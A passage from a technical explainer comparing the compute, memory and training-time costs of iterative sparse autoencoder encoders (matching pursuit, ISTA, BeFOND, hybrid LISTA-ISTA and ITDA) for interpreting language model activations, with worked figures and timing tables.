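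Each ISTA step first reconstructs the input from the current code, which takes 0.2 million multiply-adds if 85 latents are active and 75 million if all of them are. It then scores the atoms against the residual, which always takes 75 million. Eighty-five steps therefore take between 6.4 and 12.8 billion multiply-adds. The number of steps needed depends on how strongly the atoms overlap. In the three-atom example, ISTA needed 96 steps to remove two false latents.

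### Storing the overlaps

After selecting an atom, matching pursuit can update every atom's score by subtracting a multiple of one column of the Gram matrix. If that matrix is in memory, each update takes 32,768 multiply-adds, compared with 75 million to recompute the scores from scratch.

| Encoder, 85 steps | Scoring from scratch | With a stored Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 6.4 billion | 78 million |
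| ISTA, 85 latents active | 6.4 billion | 310 million |
| ISTA, all latents active | 12.8 billion | 90 billion |

With the stored matrix, matching pursuit takes about 4 per cent more arithmetic than a one-pass encoder. The steps still run in sequence, and each token requires reading different columns from memory, so the saving in time would be smaller than the saving in arithmetic. ISTA benefits less because it changes every active latent at each step and needs a column for each. The stored matrix makes ISTA slower once more than about 2,500 latents are active.

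The Gram matrix has $32{,}768^2$ (about 1.07 billion) entries and takes up 4.3 GB at 32 bits per entry. Its size grows with the square of the number of latents, so with 524,288 latents it would take up 1.1 TB.

Computing the matrix means scoring every atom against every other, which takes as much arithmetic as scoring 32,768 tokens. For a fixed dictionary, this happens once, and the matrix saves that much arithmetic after about 400 tokens. During training, every update changes the atoms and makes the stored matrix out of date. Recomputing it for each batch of 4,096 tokens adds the equivalent of eight scoring passes per token. That is far fewer than the 85 passes it replaces, but backpropagating through the matrix would require a second array of the same size for its gradients. With 524,288 latents, recomputing would add 128 passes per token, which is more than the 85 it replaces.

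Chanin's implementation does not use this shortcut, so each of its steps takes as much computation as a full one-pass encoding.

### Training times on Gemma-2-2b

Chanin trained SAEs on 300 million tokens with one Nvidia H100 GPU. A comparable standard SAE took about 2 hours to train. MP-SAEs with a residual threshold and a maximum number of steps took about 24 hours, and without those limits training could easily take more than 100 hours.

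The version with a fixed 85 steps trained more than three times as fast as the version that stopped at a threshold, although both used about 85 latents per token. This is probably because a GPU processes a whole batch together, so the slowest token determines how many steps the batch needs. The threshold version could take up to 300 steps, and a large batch usually contains a token that comes close to that limit. The ratio of 300 to 85 is about 3.5, which is consistent with the measured speedup. Early stopping therefore reduces the number of active latents on simple inputs but saves little time unless the implementation removes finished tokens from the batch. Chanin recommends the fixed version.

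Even the fixed version would take several times as long to train as a standard SAE, and 300 million tokens is a short run. At the speed of the 24-hour runs, a billion tokens would take more than three days, compared with less than seven hours for a standard SAE.

Iterative encoders still require extra compute after training. Chanin found two SAEBench tests too slow to run, though he thought they could probably be optimised. Storing the Gram matrix would be one way to speed them up, since the dictionary no longer changes after training.

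### BeFOND's tokens and hours

BeFOND, the method with on/off latents, also avoids storing the Gram matrix. At each step, it computes $Dq$, the average reconstruction under the current probabilities $q$, and then scores the atoms against that reconstruction. Every latent has a nonzero probability of being on, so both computations take a full pass through the dictionary.

In the synthetic test with 16,384 latents, Vafaii and colleagues trained with a random number of inference steps between 1 and 10, then used 200 in the final test. On Gemma, they allowed up to 100 steps in training and used 10 for evaluation. Those 10 steps take about as much compute as 21 scoring passes, about a quarter of what matching pursuit needs for 85 selections.

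They also timed training on the first million tokens or so, using eight Nvidia H200 GPUs:

| Latents | BeFOND | BatchTopK | Mean-field with Adam | BeFOND relative to BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 33 s | 2.7 s | 2.7 s | 12 times |
| 65k | 119 s | 9.2 s | 10.2 s | 13 times |
| 131k | 235 s | 17.9 s | 19.9 s | 13 times |
| 524k | 989 s | 70.1 s | 78.3 s | 14 times |

The mean-field baseline took 20 inference steps per token but was nearly as fast as BatchTopK. By operation count it should have been several times slower, so implementation differences must matter a great deal. The baseline ran in JAX, while BatchTopK and BeFOND used PyTorch. The baseline's speed also suggests that much of BeFOND's extra time may come from work other than inference. BeFOND solves systems of linear equations for each dictionary update and runs separate inference to update its prior.

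With 524k latents, BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's probing accuracy after training on about 1,300 times fewer tokens. The saving in training time is smaller because BeFOND takes longer per token. If a Gemma Scope SAE takes as long per token as BatchTopK, these timings imply that BeFOND's training time was about 95 times shorter.

BeFOND compares less favorably with BatchTopK. BatchTopK used 50 million tokens to reach practically the same accuracy that BeFOND reached with 6 million, but at the measured speeds, BatchTopK's training would take about 58 minutes and BeFOND's about 99. BeFOND reached higher scores by 50 million tokens, but that run would take almost 14 hours. BatchTopK could train on about 700 million tokens in that time, and Vafaii and colleagues did not test whether the extra data would close the gap.

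The timings exclude the language model's computation. For a very large model, producing the activations may take more compute than training the SAE. In that case, a method that needs fewer tokens has a larger advantage.

### Gradients through a chain of selections

Backpropagation through matching pursuit follows the coefficients and subtractions but not the selections. For a selected atom $d$, each subtraction is

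$$r^{(t)} = (I - d\,d^\top)\, r^{(t-1)}.$$

During backpropagation, the gradient passes through the same matrix. If $d$ has length $\rho$, the matrix multiplies the part of the gradient along $d$ by $1 - \rho^2$ and leaves the rest unchanged. A chain of 85 steps therefore cannot amplify the gradient as long as no atom is longer than $\sqrt{2}$. Atoms of length 1 are well within this limit.

The loss can jump when the encoder's selection changes. In the three-atom example in the plane, the input $(3, 1)$ gives latents 1 and 3 the same score of 3. If the encoder selects latent 1 first, latent 2 accounts for the remainder and the squared error after two steps is zero. If it selects latent 3 first, it selects latent 1 next and the squared error is 0.64. A tiny rotation of $d_3$ determines which latent the encoder selects first, but the gradient doesn't reflect the resulting jump in the loss.

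How much these jumps disturb training is unclear, though they did not keep Chanin's MP-SAEs from reconstructing well.

### Step sizes and memory in ISTA

ISTA has no discrete selection, but its codes diverge if the step size is too large. The usual step size, one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, is half the limit for convergence with a fixed dictionary.

A large dictionary requires small steps. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix add up to the number of atoms if each atom has length 1, and at most 2,304 eigenvalues can be nonzero. With 32,768 atoms, the largest eigenvalue is at least 14, so the usual step size is at most 0.07. The limit is much lower if the atoms share a direction. If every atom had a component of 0.1 along one common direction, the largest eigenvalue would be at least 328 and the step size at most 0.003.

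The limit on the step size depends on the atoms, so it changes during training. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) therefore describes a method that re-estimates the largest eigenvalue as training proceeds. The experiments used small image datasets and a two-layer model in which the second layer encodes the first layer's code. Multiplying the usual step size by 1.5 made ISTA's reconstructions worse, especially on the handwritten digits of MNIST. This step would still be below the convergence limit for a single layer, but Fujita's model updates both layers at once, and a step that is safe for each layer separately may not be safe for both together.

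Backpropagation through ISTA repeatedly multiplies the gradient by $I - \eta D^\top D$ and zeroes its entries for inactive latents. At the usual step size, none of these steps amplifies the gradient. If $\eta$ times the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$ rises to 2.2, the gradient grows along one direction by a factor of 1.2 per step, or about 9,000 over 50 steps, provided the latents involved stay active.

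Backpropagation also requires storing the intermediate results. One full code of 32,768 entries for each of 4,096 tokens takes 0.54 GB, so 100 ISTA steps would take 54 GB. Matching pursuit can use less memory because the backward pass needs the residuals and the selected atoms but not all the scores. Storing 85 residuals per token takes 3.2 GB for the same batch.

Fujita avoids most of this by treating the finished code as a constant when updating the dictionary. If the code minimises the same loss that trains the dictionary, the gradient is still exact, because a small change in the code would not change the loss to first order. After only a few steps, the code has not reached the minimum, so the gradient is approximate. Fujita reports that this saves memory and makes training more stable, but does not compare it with full backpropagation.

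BeFOND also updates its dictionary without backpropagating through inference, so it does not store the intermediate probabilities. It handles the step-size problem differently: its pull towards the prior multiplies any deviation from the prior log-odds by the exact factor $e^{-\beta h}$, which is below 1 for any positive step size $h$. An ordinary step would multiply the deviation by $1 - \beta h$, which makes it grow once $h$ exceeds $2/\beta$.

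BeFOND holds the inhibition between latents fixed during each step, so several overlapping latents can switch on together before they start to inhibit one another. The whole search can therefore still be unstable at some step sizes.

### Dead latents and short atoms

None of Chanin's MP-SAEs had dead latents, although he used no auxiliary loss to prevent them. TopK SAEs usually need such a loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave. MP-SAEs may not need it because their encoder subtracts each selected latent's contribution, leaving residuals that point in many directions. A latent that rarely matches a whole activation can still match one of these residuals, which would keep it in use without making it meaningful. Chanin was unsure whether MP-SAEs with more than 100,000 latents would also avoid dead ones.

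The atoms' lengths were less stable. They started at 1 but shrank in the MP-SAEs with fewer active latents, which weakens each subtraction. At length 0.9, a step removes only 81 per cent of the component it targets. Selecting a latent once reduces a component of 10 to 1.9, and selecting it again reduces it to 0.36.

Chanin asked whether short atoms are a degenerate way to lower the loss or a useful defence against interference. They may be a defence, because shorter atoms subtract less at each step, which makes an early error easier to recover from. On the input $(1, 1)$, which came from features 1 and 2, matching pursuit wrongly selected latent 3 first and pushed the score of latent 1 down to $-0.12$. If all three atoms have length 0.9, the same mistake leaves latent 1 with a score of $0.08$, so the encoder can still select it later. Training otherwise identical MP-SAEs with and without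 fixed lengths would show whether this helps in practice.

### A fast guess followed by a few corrections

A hybrid encoder starts from a one-pass guess and refines it with a few iterative steps. On the Gemma-sized dictionary, one pass followed by five ISTA steps would take between 0.45 and 0.83 billion multiply-adds per token, roughly a tenth as many as 85 matching-pursuit steps would.

Fujita tested this design with a small LISTA-style encoder followed by ISTA. Training passed gradients through the refinement steps to the encoder, so it learned to make guesses that were good starting points. Each combination of encoder depth and refinement steps had its own training runs. These are some of the results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images:

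| Encoder stages | ISTA steps | Test loss | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.499 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.457 | 0.246 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.461 | 0.191 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.474 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.504 | 0.196 |

The test loss combines reconstruction error, disagreement between the two layers and the sparsity penalty. Refinement steps reduced this loss more reliably than extra learned stages. The one-stage encoder took about 0.03 milliseconds by itself, while 100 steps of ISTA took several milliseconds. In most settings, results from the hybrid varied less between runs than those from the learned encoder alone or ISTA, though not in some deeper models.

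The gains in the table between one and five refinement steps are less than 1 per cent. Fujita measured the times for single images on a CPU, so they cannot be used to predict how the methods compare on large GPU batches. The bigger difference from SAEs is that the dictionary's first layer had 256 atoms for images of 784 pixels, so the atoms could all be linearly independent and the problem of overcompleteness need not arise.

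A few steps may also not be enough to resolve strong competition. On the input $2d_3$, each early ISTA step lowered a false latent by only about 0.008. Five such steps after a one-pass guess could improve the coefficients of an SAE's code but would barely separate latents whose atoms overlap strongly. Sun and colleagues similarly refined the codes of trained SAEs with ISTA, but their LocA-SAE avoids the extra steps.

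### Building a dictionary from activations

Another way to save compute is to avoid training the dictionary by gradient descent. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) build it from the language model's activations. The method encodes each new activation by matching pursuit on the current dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, it scales the activation to length 1 and adds it as a new atom. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and better reconstruction.

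This avoids the problems with gradients, step sizes and stored intermediate results. Each atom is also labeled with the text and token that produced it. But the order of the data may matter, because an activation is added to the dictionary only if earlier atoms explain it poorly.

Leask and colleagues say that ITDA trains 100 times faster than an SAE and uses about 1 per cent as many tokens. The token figure fits their experiments, where ITDA reached its best performance on 1.2 million tokens and the SAEs used hundreds of millions. But their timings on GPT-2 small show that ITDA was only 15 to 60 times faster, taking 8 minutes on average while SAEs took between 2 and 8 hours on comparable hardware.

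ITDA's savings come with a loss of quality that depends on the model. Leask and colleagues measured this loss by replacing the language model's activations with reconstructions and checking how much its predictions worsened. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. The researchers do not recommend ITDA as a general replacement where good SAEs already exist.

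ITDA is more attractive for models that are too large for ordinary SAE training. Leask and colleagues used a consumer GPU to build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B from a million activations. They considered SAEBench impractical at this scale because collecting the activations takes so much compute. The evidence that these dictionaries are interpretable therefore consists of selected examples, such as a latent that responds to words of surprise.

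ITDA does not reduce the compute needed for encoding, since it scores every atom again at each matching-pursuit step. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Leask and colleagues used 17,939 atoms and up to 40 active latents per token. That takes about 5.9 billion multiply-adds per token, close to the figure for the MP-SAE on Gemma. But running the model up to layer 40, where they collected the activations, takes roughly 35 billion, so the encoder adds about a sixth. Matching pursuit can therefore add relatively little compute on a very large model, even without a faster algorithm.

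The atoms themselves may be a more serious limitation. An activation usually contains several features, and ITDA stores the whole mixture as one atom. In one example, a token from a patent about a camera system had its largest coefficient on an atom from a text about electronic imaging, but it also had sizeable coefficients on atoms from texts about pregnancy and about how people walk. Subtracting such an atom removes what the two activations have in common but adds errors where they differ, which later atoms have to correct.
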